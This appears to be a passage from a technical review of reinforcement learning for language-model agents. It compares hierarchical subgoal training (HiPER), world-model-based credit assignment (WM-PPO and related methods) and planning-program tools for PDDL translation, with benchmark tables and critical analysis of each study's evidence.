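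In an invented episode, an agent has to find a cup, clean it and put it in a cabinet, for a reward of 1 at the end. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). The critic's estimate of success is 0.4 before the first turn and rises by 0.1 per turn to 0.9 before the sixth. For simplicity, the estimate is the same whether or not the agent is about to write a new subgoal.

The table compares HiPER with ordinary per-turn estimation, which gives everything the model writes in a turn the same advantage. In the failed version, the agent puts the cup in the wrong place on the sixth turn and the episode ends without a reward.

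| Subgoal | Action | Success: ordinary | Success: HiPER action | Success: HiPER subgoal | Failure: ordinary | Failure: HiPER action | Failure: HiPER subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cup | Go to counter | +0.53 | +0.20 | +0.57 | −0.24 | +0.20 | −0.33 |
| | Take cup | +0.45 | +0.10 | | −0.36 | +0.10 | |
| Clean the cup | Go to sink | +0.37 | +0.20 | +0.39 | −0.49 | +0.20 | −0.56 |
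| | Clean cup | +0.29 | +0.10 | | −0.62 | +0.10 | |
| Put it in the cabinet | Go to cabinet | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| | Put cup down | +0.10 | +0.10 | | −0.90 | −0.90 | |

In the successful version, for example, the estimate rises by 0.2 during "clean the cup" and by another 0.2 in the last segment, so that subgoal's advantage is 0.2 + 0.95 · 0.2 = 0.39.

When the episode fails, ordinary estimation discourages everything the agent did, including finding the cup. HiPER still encourages the first four actions, because their segments ended before the mistake. But it discourages the subgoals "find a cup" and "clean the cup", even though both were good. HiPER protects good actions from later mistakes much better than it protects good subgoals, which it encourages only on average over many attempts.

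Subgoals do benefit in long episodes, because the reward passes back through fewer steps. If an untrained critic estimates zero everywhere, 81% of the final reward (0.95⁴) reaches the first subgoal in an episode with 30 turns and five subgoals. With ordinary estimation and the same λ, only 23% (0.95²⁹) reaches the first turn.

### What the proofs assume

*HiPER* proves that its gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if λ = 1 and the critic makes no errors. The experiments used λ = 0.95 and a learned critic, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them, although the same is true of most uses of PPO.

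A second proof, under the same assumptions, shows that HiPER's advantages for actions vary no more than ordinary ones, which should make learning steadier. They vary less because the critic's estimate at the end of the segment replaces everything that happens later, and because the critic takes the current subgoal into account. The proof doesn't cover the advantages of subgoals. With λ = 1, a subgoal's advantage is the total later reward minus V(s), which is essentially the ordinary estimate. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect better execution of subgoals, but not better choice of them.

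### Results

The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 for 150 updates. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. GiGPO, the best earlier method, compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 5.5 | 14.1 | 19.5 |
| PPO | 68.2 | 51.5 | 82.8 | 68.7 |
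| GRPO | 71.1 | 56.8 | 85.4 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 67.4 | 90.8 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 95.3 | 71.4 | 97.4 | 83.3 |

With the 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER scored 6.6 points higher than GiGPO on ALFWorld. The abstract gives its lead on WebShop as 8.3 points, but the scores differ by 8.1. HiPER also learned faster, passing 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 updates, compared with roughly 140 for PPO and GRPO. On the tasks with two objects, which require an agent to keep track of the most, HiPER scored 95.5% and GiGPO 79.2%.

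The GiGPO scores come from that method's own paper. In an independent comparison, Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HIPIF*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with HiPER and with GiGPO. HiPER reached 88.3% on ALFWorld and GiGPO 93.8%, and HiPER was about 15 points behind in two other environments. This comparison has problems too, since the table lists identical ALFWorld scores for PPO, another method and a version of Diao and colleagues' system without subgoals. Still, HiPER's lead over GiGPO is uncertain. *TrajEvolve* (2026), a later method for assigning credit, reached 92.2% on ALFWorld and 71.9% on WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so HiPER has no clear advantage on WebShop at that size either.

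### How much comes from the format

HiPER changes both what the model writes and how training assigns credit. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers also trained the other methods with HiPER's output format. The usual format, ReAct, has the model reason freely and then act. These are ALFWorld success rates for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | ReAct format | HiPER's format |
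|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2 | 81.3 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| HiPER | – | 95.3 |
| HiPER without the KEEP penalty | – | 76.6 |

PPO is the most informative comparison because HiPER is a version of PPO. The format alone raised PPO's score by 13.1 points, and the rest of HiPER added another 14.0. But the format didn't help GRPO, and it reduced HiPER's lead over GiGPO to 4.2 points. The format also leaves out the free reasoning, so PPO's gain may not come entirely from writing subgoals.

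The other 14 points can't all be due to the credit method. HiPER also subtracts a small penalty from the reward whenever the model writes KEEP, to stop it from keeping one subgoal for a whole episode. Without this penalty, HiPER scored 76.6%, less than PPO with the same format. Any penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 brought the score above 90%. Without results for PPO with both the format and the penalty, we can't tell whether the credit method helps on its own or only in combination with the penalty.

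One result suggests that the quality of the credit matters. When the researchers replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter critic with one a third the size, overall success fell from 95.3% to 87.5%, and success on tasks with two objects fell from 91.3% to 39.3%.

### How long subgoals last

A subgoal that changes every turn does little more than describe the next action. *HiPER* reports that switching became more frequent early in training and then settled, with subgoals lasting several turns. For *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reran the released code on smaller models with the KEEP penalty switched off. At the end of training, the agents replaced a one-turn-old subgoal on 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop.

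Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues then lowered the advantage of the switching decision by 0.1 whenever the model dropped a subgoal after one turn or kept one that had already lasted eight turns. They did not change the advantages of subgoals and actions. The table shows success rates in percent at each run's best point.

| Model | Environment | HiPER, no KEEP penalty | With the new penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
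| Qwen3-0.6B | ALFWorld | 83.3 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | WebShop | 61.4 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ALFWorld | 28.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | WebShop | 1.8 | 17.6 |

Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the 95% interval for the first gain is 0.2 to 16.0 points. With Qwen, subgoals now lasted an average of about four turns in ALFWorld and three in WebShop.

Oddly, a penalty for keeping subgoals helped in one study, and a penalty for dropping them early helped in the other. This is probably because the decision to switch is unstable without a constraint, and can drift toward switching too rarely or too often depending on the model. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues didn't test whether a well-tuned KEEP penalty would have worked as well as their own. Both studies improved results by changing how long the agent commits to a subgoal, without directly rewarding it for choosing a better one.

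### Whether the subgoals got better

*HiPER* contains no measure of subgoal quality apart from success. Its evidence consists of switching statistics and three sample episodes. In one episode, the agent wrote the sensible subgoals "find a knife", "clean the knife 1" and "put a clean knife in sidetable". In the other two, the subgoals did little more than restate the task. One agent had just picked up a cup when it wrote "cool the cup and put it in a cabinet", which was everything that remained to be done. In the WebShop episode, the first subgoal repeated most of the shopping instruction, and the only later change was to move "bright aqua" nearer the front.

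Having a language model grade the plans may not help much either. Oota and colleagues had a model score ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 and found almost no relation between a plan's score and success on the task (the correlation was never above 0.18). DeepSeek-V4's step-by-step plans scored 2.84 and led to success 64% of the time. With several attempts per task, the same model succeeded 91% of the time, although its plans scored only 2.53. Most scores were close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a correlation, but the scores still couldn't replace testing the plans with an executor.

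Diao and colleagues come closer to rewarding the content of a subgoal. Their method penalises a subgoal that names an object absent from the environment. In successful attempts, it also penalises one that ends with a message such as "Nothing happens". Removing these penalties, together with those for repeated actions and formatting errors, lowered ALFWorld success from 96.1% to 90.3%. How much of that drop came from removing the subgoal penalties is unknown.

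### Planners that learn from what an executor can do

Another option is to give the planner and the executor separate networks, but the credit can still go to the wrong one. In *Multi²* (2026), which uses separate networks for ALFWorld, the extra reward for completing subgoals trains only the executor.

*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) trains the planner, a 14-billion-parameter language model, on the results of the executor, a small network. The environment is a crafting game with instructions such as "craft a furnace and then collect wood". The language model writes several plans for each instruction, and the small network learns to follow them by reinforcement learning. The researchers then run each plan many times and train the language model to prefer the plans that succeed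 more often. The small network trains again on the preferred plans, and the cycle can repeat.

After two cycles, they compared these planners with ones that had no such training. Every executor received the same amount of practice. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Planner | Training instructions with several goals | New combinations of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on results | 30 | 11 |
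| Not trained on results, but with weak plans removed | 34 | 10 |
| Trained on results | 36 | 17 |

Removing weak plans gave most of the benefit on the training instructions but none on new combinations, where only the trained planner did better. This comparison is better evidence of improved subgoals than HiPER provides, because the planner's training is the only deliberate difference between the first and last rows. However, the executors also learned from different plans, so some of the gain may come from plans that are easier to learn from. The numbers are also uncertain, because in the main results the same system scored 21% rather than 36% on the training instructions after the same amount of practice.

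*SCOPE* uses a language model only once, before training begins. The model reads 50 demonstrations of a text-based crafting game and writes a program that divides any demonstration into subgoals, such as having six birch planks. Two small networks, with about 11 million parameters in total, learn from 500,000 demonstrations divided this way. One proposes subgoals and the other carries them out. Each then improves through reinforcement learning in a simulation of the game. The system won 56% of its games, compared with 58% when the researchers designed the subgoals by hand. An earlier system that used GPT-3.5 throughout each game won 52%.

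The executor had finished its training before reinforcement learning of the planner began. In the version with hand-designed subgoals, success rose steadily during this second stage, so the rise must have come from the planner. It learned to propose easier subgoals when the executor couldn't reach the original ones. When the researchers replaced the planner with a fixed list of achievable subgoals from a successful demonstration, the success rate was only 24%. This comparison exaggerates the value of the planner's training, because even an untrained planner, unlike a fixed list, could propose a new subgoal after a mistake.

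## Predicting consequences: world models as a training signal

HiPER's critic learns only from what the agent did. If the agent puts a dirty cup in the cabinet and fails, training doesn't show what would have happened at the sink. A world model predicts what the environment will show after a given action, so a training method can use it to compare several actions when the agent has taken only one.

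Predicting consequences should help an agent choose subgoals, since a subgoal is useful only if its result makes the goal more likely. But an agent can predict a result correctly and still not know whether it is closer to success. Gao and colleagues give an example from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science experiments. The agent has to pick out a non-living thing with the command "focus on" and then move it into a box. Air is non-living, and the game accepts "focus on air" and continues as normal. The task is then impossible because air can't go in the box, but the agent can't see this in the next observation. When the researchers let agents continue after "focus on air", none of 24 attempts succeeded. When the agent went to the hallway at that step instead, 19 of 24 succeeded.

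Gao and colleagues' method, WM-PPO (November 2026), therefore has a critic judge what the world model predicts.

### Choosing between predicted results

The researchers first tried the idea on a fixed agent in ALFWorld, the household simulation. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, partly trained with PPO. At every step it generated four candidate actions, and they compared ways of picking one.

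| How the agent's action was picked | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among the four | 56.9 |
| Critic's value of the next state, predicted by an untrained world model | 61.7 |
| Critic's value of the next state, predicted by a trained world model | 66.4 |
| Critic's value of the real next state | 70.4 |

For the last row, they ran each candidate action for one step in a copy of the game. The same model proposed the actions in every row, so the differences in score come from how the agent chose among them. Little of the gain came from finding actions that completed the task immediately. An agent that took such an action when it was among the candidates, and otherwise followed the majority, scored 59.5%.

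The real next states are an unfairly high standard because they let the agent see inside a drawer before deciding to open it. Removing newly revealed objects from the real observations lowered success to 59.1%. A world model can only guess at such objects. Its predictions were exact for 99.7% of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects, a fifth of the total. The model could still estimate whether the object the agent needed would be there, with an AUROC of 0.81.

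The critic was the weaker part. It correctly ranked only 57% of 195 pairs of actions that differed in how often the agent went on to succeed. Its accuracy rose to 71% in the quarter of pairs where the values it gave the two resulting states differed most.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the agent could learn from these comparisons and then act alone. The agent played 500 new games, and the researchers trained it once to favour the candidates that the world model and critic had ranked highest, without using any reward from the games. Its success rate when acting alone rose from 57.1% to 65.3%. The same amount of training on majority votes left it at 56.9%, so the gain came from the comparisons.

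### Training on the comparisons

WM-PPO makes these comparisons throughout reinforcement learning. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent has to make orange paint and then focus on it. The bowl contains red and yellow paint, and the agent writes "mix bowl" three times and "focus on orange paint" once. The world model predicts that mixing will produce orange paint and that the game will reject the focus command because there is no orange paint yet. The critic gives the first predicted result a value 0.153 higher than the second.

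Each of the four candidates then gets an extra advantage, on top of PPO's usual advantages for the actions that the agent takes:

A = w · (z − z̄)

Here z is 1 for the preferred action and 0 for any other, z̄ is the average of z over the four candidates, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. With w = 1, each "mix bowl" gets 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 and "focus on orange paint" gets −0.75. In this case the agent eventually succeeded after either action, so the outcome reward did not favor mixing first.

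The weight w depends on how reliable similar comparisons have been. In each round of training, the agent plays one main attempt at each of 64 tasks and three branches, which restart from a random step of the main attempt with a different action. Each branch tests a comparison. It scores +1 if only the preferred action led to success, −1 if only the other one did, and 0 if the outcomes were the same. The researchers sort the comparisons into three groups by the size of the gap between the critic's values. The weight for a group is

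w = n/(n + 40) · g/0.05, limited to between 0 and 1

where n is the number of tests in the last four rounds and g is their average score. With 160 tests and an average of 0.04, w is 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64. A group with fewer than 20 tests gets a weight of zero.

The predictions also train the critic, which uses the average value of the four predicted results as an additional target for its estimate of the current state. After training, the agent acts without the critic or the world model.

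### Results on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld

ScienceWorld is the harder environment. Agents write commands as free text from 25 templates, and a command that the game can't interpret wastes a step. Focusing on the wrong object usually ends the task in failure. In both environments, the agent had 40 steps and received a reward only for completing the task. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs except in the fourth row, which is from a single run.

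| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5 | 39.3 |
| PPO with about 40% more steps in the environment | 83.1 | 43.8 |
| Branches, but no comparisons | 78.5 | 40.8 |
| Comparisons, with a world model that stops learning | 76.3 | 38.7 |
| Comparisons, without the additional critic target | 88.4 | 47.2 |
| WM-PPO | 87.5 | 52.9 |

The 24-point gain over PPO on ALFWorld overstates the value of prediction. Branching alone raised success to 78.5%, which leaves about 10 points for the comparisons. The gap also shrinks when the agents sample their actions instead of always taking the most probable one. PPO's score then rises from 63.5% to 71.0%, while WM-PPO scores 87.8%. With longer training, one PPO run reached 89.8% with sampling, so WM-PPO mainly makes learning faster on ALFWorld.

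The ScienceWorld result is stronger evidence. WM-PPO scored well above PPO there, and about six points above the best alternative method, which scored 46.5% in a single run. Late in training, in the tests with the largest gaps where the two actions led to different outcomes, the preferred action had the better outcome 84% of the time. Some of that accuracy came from predicting that an action would end the task, in which case the result is already known and the critic isn't needed. When neither action was predicted to end the task, the comparisons agreed with the real outcomes only 62% of the time.

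WM-PPO also used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO, so it makes the most sense when steps in the real environment are slow or expensive.

### Whether the agent learned to do first things first

Unlike HiPER's agent, these agents don't write subgoals, so Gao and colleagues looked at the order of the agents' actions. In ALFWorld, WM-PPO beat PPO by 31.5 points on tasks where the agent has to heat, cool or clean an object before putting it away, and by 21.5 points on tasks where it only has to place one.

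In the tasks with an extra step, PPO agents put the object away too early in 41% of the attempts in which they picked it up, compared with 17% for WM-PPO agents. This looks like a difference in choice rather than skill, because the agent was already holding the object and had the list of furniture, so it didn't have to search for the microwave or the sink. But the difference didn't appear in every run. One of the three PPO agents completed the heating, cooling or cleaning in all 91 attempts in which it picked up the object, and put it away too early in only 10 of them. PPO also learned the right order when it was trained for more steps in the environment.

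In ScienceWorld, the researchers counted how often an agent focused on an answer too early, using a definition they had fixed beforehand for each type of task. In chemistry tasks, for example, a focus was premature if the agent had not yet mixed something that produced a new substance, and in melting-point tasks, if it had not yet read a thermometer. The table gives the percentage of attempts with a premature focus.

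| Tasks | PPO | PPO, more steps | Comparisons only | WM-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding something (72 games) | 19.4 | 19.0 | 21.3 | 6.9 |
| Melting point (18 games) | 74.1 | 79.6 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Chemistry (52 games) | 51.3 | 42.9 | 45.5 | 47.4 |
| All multi-step tasks (188 games) | 28.7 | 26.8 | 28.7 | 22.0 |

The last row includes 46 games in which a premature focus is impossible. WM-PPO's advantage is clear only in the finding tasks. The measure is also least informative about the order of steps in these tasks, because a premature focus there means choosing an object that doesn't qualify, such as an object in the starting room when the right one is elsewhere.

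The chemistry tasks are a better test of prerequisites, and WM-PPO did no better on them than PPO with more steps. One of the three WM-PPO agents focused too early in every chemistry game, and the other two did so in about 21% of theirs. The method may therefore teach the right order in some runs but not others. Over all the multi-step tasks, the three WM-PPO agents ranged from 13.3% to 35.1%, and the worst did worse than any PPO agent.

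The agents trained with comparisons but without the additional critic target solved 47.2% of the ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 39.3% for PPO, but they focused too early as often as PPO did. Their gain must have come from something else, and better execution is a likely explanation. By the end of training, the game rejected 30.5% of their commands in multi-step tasks, compared with 37.5% for PPO and 29.5% for WM-PPO.

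But valid commands don't guarantee good choices. The agent whose world model stopped learning had the lowest share of rejected commands, 17.8%, but 62.6% of its multi-step training attempts ended with the agent focusing on the wrong thing. So the evidence that WM-PPO improved the choice of intermediate steps is real but uneven, and WM-PPO improved execution at the same time.

### Learning to predict without judging the result

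A simpler approach is to train the agent itself to predict observations, without a critic. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds this task to ordinary reinforcement learning. Its method, PaW, trains on observations the agent has already received and concentrates on the steps where the agent was least certain what to do. With GRPO and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PaW raised success from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% on the shopping tasks in WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were three to four percentage points.

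When Gao and colleagues ran PaW with PPO in their own setup, it scored 85.4% on ALFWorld, nearly as high as WM-PPO, but 35.6% on ScienceWorld, below plain PPO. Each figure is from one run, and Gao and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters, whereas Lu and colleagues trained the whole model. If the pattern holds, learning to predict consequences is enough for routine household tasks, and judging the predictions matters more when a harmless-looking step can ruin the attempt.

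An agent can also learn to predict consequences before it learns to act. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with expert demonstrations, which show only the results of the expert's own actions. At each step of the ALFWorld demonstrations, they also tried eight other actions and recorded what happened, which increased the number of examples from 21,031 to 189,279. The model learned first to predict these results and then to imitate the expert, with the same total number of training updates as for imitation alone.

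In a second method, called self-reflection, the model reads the real results of the expert's action and of at most a few alternatives. It then explains why the expert's action was better and trains on that explanation together with the action. The table gives success rates in percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Test | Imitation only | Prediction, then imitation | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
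| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Travel planning | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Self-reflection did much better than prediction on ScienceWorld and travel planning, where an action has to fit conditions that other steps create. This supports the idea that an agent benefits most when training connects the result of an action to the goal. On ScienceWorld, however, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models gained about as much from prediction as from self-reflection, so the large difference there may be specific to one model. The results themselves also mattered, since the model's ALFWorld score fell to 74.2%, below imitation alone, when it explained the expert's actions without seeing what any action led to.

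The early advantage remained after reinforcement learning. After the same GRPO training, the 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict reached 97.7% on ALFWorld and 91.4% on WebShop, compared with 93.8% and 80.5% for the one that had only imitated. Zhang and colleagues report success rates but not the agents' intermediate aims, so it isn't clear whether the early advantage came from better subgoals.

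### Training on prediction at a large scale

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, trained language models to simulate seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, search engines and phone apps. The full training used more than 10 million recorded interactions. To test whether learning to predict makes a model a better agent, the team applied only the final stage, reinforcement learning for accurate predictions, to a separate 35-billion-parameter model with none of this training. The gains below therefore don't depend on the recorded interactions.

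During this stage, the model predicted one response at a time and never used a tool. It then took seven tests that require many steps and tools, and improved on all of them.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing software) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
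| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday digital work) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (calling functions) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The last three tests cover kinds of tasks that the prediction training did not include. But the comparison lacks a model trained for equally long on some other reasoning task. Predicting a terminal's output takes careful reasoning over long texts, and practice at that could help an agent even if it never predicted anything while working.

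The agents' reasoning provides some evidence that prediction itself helped. When the model stated what it expected to happen next in Terminal-Bench tasks, it was right 69.9% of the time before the training and 78.3% after. In one task, it had to set up a mailing list on a mail server, which kept rejecting the list's address as an unknown recipient. Before the training, the model expected the server to choose a delivery route first and check the recipient later, so it kept changing the routing settings until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient first, so it aimed to add the address to the list of known recipients, and completed the task. Here a better prediction clearly led to a better subgoal, but this is a single example that the team chose.

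The team also used its largest model to simulate an environment for training other agents. Realism alone was not enough to help. On Tool Decathlon, a test with 32 software applications, an agent's score fell from 32.4% to 31.5% after training in a plain simulation. It rose to 36.1% when the simulator had instructions about each environment's hidden state and which difficulties to introduce, such as failed calls and incomplete results.

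For search tasks, the simulator was instructed to keep full answers out of its search summaries. The agent trained with it learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 to 4.0 per attempt. An agent trained with a live search engine learned to open fewer, going from 2.5 to 1.5, because real summaries often contained enough information. The simulator-trained agent scored 50.3% on WideSearch, and the other scored 45.6%. The designers of a simulated environment can therefore influence which subgoals an agent learns to pursue, such as opening the source page.

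### Consulting a world model while acting

A world model can also advise an agent that receives no training. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, WorldEvolver. The agent drafts an action, the world model predicts the result, and the agent reads the prediction before deciding what to do. The agent and the world model are the same language model with different prompts. The world model improves by storing what happened after earlier actions and writing rules from its mistakes, such as expecting an object that turned out to be missing.

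The WorldEvolver paper compared its system with two earlier designs. RAWM-φ looks up similar cases in a fixed collection, and ITP-I imagines several steps ahead. The tests covered eight settings, combining two environments (ALFWorld and ScienceWorld), two language models and two prompting styles. A task counted as solved if the agent completed it in any of five attempts.

| World model | Average success over the eight settings (%) | Settings worse than with no world model |
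|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | – |
| RAWM-φ | 41.0 | 8 |
| ITP-I | 38.6 | 7 |
| WorldEvolver, all predictions shown | 44.7 | 4 |
| WorldEvolver, only confident predictions shown | 47.5 | 2 |

Most of the world models made the agents worse. Filtering out predictions that the model itself had assigned a low probability turned a small average loss into a small gain. Only the weaker of the two language models, Gemma-4-26B, gained, improving in all four of its settings. GPT-5.4-mini improved in two settings and got worse in two, and all four differences were within the statistical uncertainty.

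Inaccurate predictions explain only part of this. With Gemma, WorldEvolver raised the share of exactly correct predictions on ALFWorld from 3.6% to 52.9%, but showing the agent every prediction raised its success only from 23.9% to 24.6% with the standard prompt, and lowered it with the other prompt. In a separate prediction test on ScienceWorld, clearing the stored experience before each attempt cut the share of exactly correct predictions from 51.6% to 20.7%, but clearing it between tasks lowered the agent's success by only about one point. Zhang and colleagues point out that a wrong prediction does harm only if it changes the agent's action and the agent can't recover afterwards. By the same reasoning, a correct prediction doesn't help if the agent would have taken the same action without it.

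WorldEvolver also leaves the agent to judge whether a predicted result is good for the task. When Gao and colleagues had a trained critic make that judgment, predictions helped even strong agents. Their PPO agent scored 89.8% on ALFWorld by itself and 92.5% when the critic chose among the predicted results of its candidate actions. The two studies used different models and rules, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the difference between them fits the ScienceWorld results, where learning to predict helped little until training also included judgments of what the predictions meant for the goal.

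## Calling a planning program: what a tool adds

A language model can call a tool, an outside program such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a planning program. A tool may improve a system's plans even if the model has learned nothing. Whether training with tools improves the subgoals the model itself proposes is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from search and code tools.

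### Translating a task into a formal problem

Suppose a tower consists of blocks 1, 3, 5, 4 and 2, from top to bottom, and someone wants every block on the table. Instead of planning the moves, a model can translate the request into a PDDL task file:

```
(define (problem five-blocks)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects b1 b2 b3 b4 b5)
  (:init (arm-empty) (clear b1) (on b1 b3) (on b3 b5)
         (on b5 b4) (on b4 b2) (on-table b2))
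  (:goal (and (on-table b1) (on-table b2) (on-table b3)
              (on-table b4) (on-table b5))))
```

A planning program reads this file together with the rules of Blocksworld and returns eight actions, which unstack blocks 1, 3, 5 and 4 in turn and put each one down. The file contains no subgoals, and the program works out that block 1 has to move before block 3. A success therefore shows that the model can state a problem, but not that it can choose intermediate steps.

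Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, tested three models as planners and as translators for a planning program, using 200 Blocksworld problems with 5 to 100 blocks. As planners, all three had fallen to 20% accuracy or lower at 30 blocks. As a translator, Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 100% up to 100 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a weaker model that doesn't reason at length, stayed above 70% until 80 blocks but dropped to 30% at 100. It often invented starting facts or left out goals.

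The researchers then had Qwen translate one sentence at a time. One call listed the blocks, each later call turned a sentence into a line of PDDL, and a program joined the lines. Accuracy at 100 blocks rose from 30% to 100%. This works because each fact can be translated on its own. A plan is harder to split up, because whether a move is valid depends on all the moves before it.

For the largest problems, a translation score of 100% means that every problem was translated perfectly, not that the system produced a plan. The planning program ran out of time on the bigger problems, so Jiang and colleagues compared each file with a reference file and counted an exact match as a solved problem. A correct file does guarantee that a plan exists, because every Blocksworld problem has a solution.

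Translation also gets harder when a short description stands for a very large problem, such as thousands of blocks with all the even-numbered ones in one stack, because the file that lists every fact becomes very long. Jiang and colleagues instead had the models write a Python program that generates the file. This was more accurate than writing the file directly in nearly all of the four domains they tested, especially on larger problems. Direct planning almost always failed.

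### Why these planners did worse than the competition results suggest

A limit of 20% at 30 blocks is hard to reconcile with the competition results, where the best models solved most of the Blocksworld tasks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives enough detail for a comparison.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Corrêa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
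| Models | Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and others |
| Form of the task | Prose, with the rules also in PDDL | PDDL |
| Help in the prompt | A three-line illustration of the format | Two worked examples from other domains and a checklist |
| Number of blocks | 5 to 100 | 5 to 477 |
| Result without tools | 20% or lower at 30 blocks | 35, 34 and 21 of 45 tasks for the three named models |

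Task size can't be the main explanation, because the competition tasks were often larger. Putting every block on the table first also solves any 30-block problem in at most about 120 actions, and Gemini 3 Pro solved every task of up to 422 steps in one of Bohnet and colleagues' series.

The choice of models probably matters most. With the same competition prompt, GPT-4.1 solved only three of the 45 tasks, so a weaker model can fail badly on tasks that a stronger model solves. Jiang and colleagues tested two models from cheaper, faster lines and an older model without long reasoning.

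The prompt may have made the models' plans worse. Its illustration includes the line "pick-up block1 hand", but the actual action is "pickup" and takes only a block. A model that copied this format would produce a plan that was invalid from the first step. No one has tested the same models with both prompts, so the size of this effect is unknown. The study supports translation for these models, but it doesn't show that language models in general can't plan for 30 blocks.

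A planning program doesn't always improve the strongest models' results. The best program in the competition study, Scorpion Maidu, solved 29 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks, so Gemini 3 Pro would have solved six fewer by translating the tasks perfectly and leaving the planning to the program. But Scorpion Maidu did much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro in Rovers (31 tasks against 16) and Miconic (45 against 36). A tool's value therefore depends partly on knowing when to call it. A system that used whichever of these two did better in each domain would have solved 279 of the 360 tasks, compared with 245 for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone and 234 for the program.

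### How the benefit depends on the model

La Malfa and colleagues built a system that translates a request into PDDL, runs a planning program, and uses the program's error messages to decide which part of the translation to repair. The system allows at most four rounds of repairs. The table shows average success on four PlanBench domains.

| Model | Alone (%) | With the planning program (%) |
|---|---|---|
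| GPT-5-mini | 76.6 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7 | 89.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.6 | 97.8 |

Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing because it already solved nearly all the problems. GPT-5.4 gained the most, but its low score without the planning program may reflect a low reasoning setting, in which case the program made up for reasoning the model could have done itself.

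The tool can also make results worse. On hard Sokoban puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78% to 20% with the system and Gemini 3 Flash from 76% to 68%, while GPT-5 rose from 34% to 40%. A mistake in translation can cause a failure on a problem that the model would have solved directly. On scheduling tasks, such as finding a time for a meeting, GPT-5-mini improved from 38.0% to 51.5% on average, but the two stronger models gained little or lost slightly.

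### Learning from the planning program's verdict

A planning program can report that a file is unreadable or that no plan exists. A model can use this feedback to revise its current answer, or a training algorithm can use it to change the model.

*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it in both ways. In one example, a logistics file omits the road between two locations. The program can read the file but finds no plan because the truck can't move. The model then gets a message about the missing connection and adds it. This only revises the file, and the model may make the same mistake next time.

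Before that stage, they train the model by supervised fine-tuning on correct files. They also use pairs of better and worse files that a planning program has checked in advance, so the program's checks affect the training, although the model doesn't learn from its own attempts. The table gives the percentage of readable files for which the program found a plan.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Trained, with revision |
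|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 | 80.1 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 32.4 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5 | 29.7 | 37.6 |

For the first three models, fine-tuning provided most of the gain and revision added little. GPT-OSS-20B got worse with fine-tuning, and revision only returned it to its original performance. The results don't isolate the effect of the paired files.

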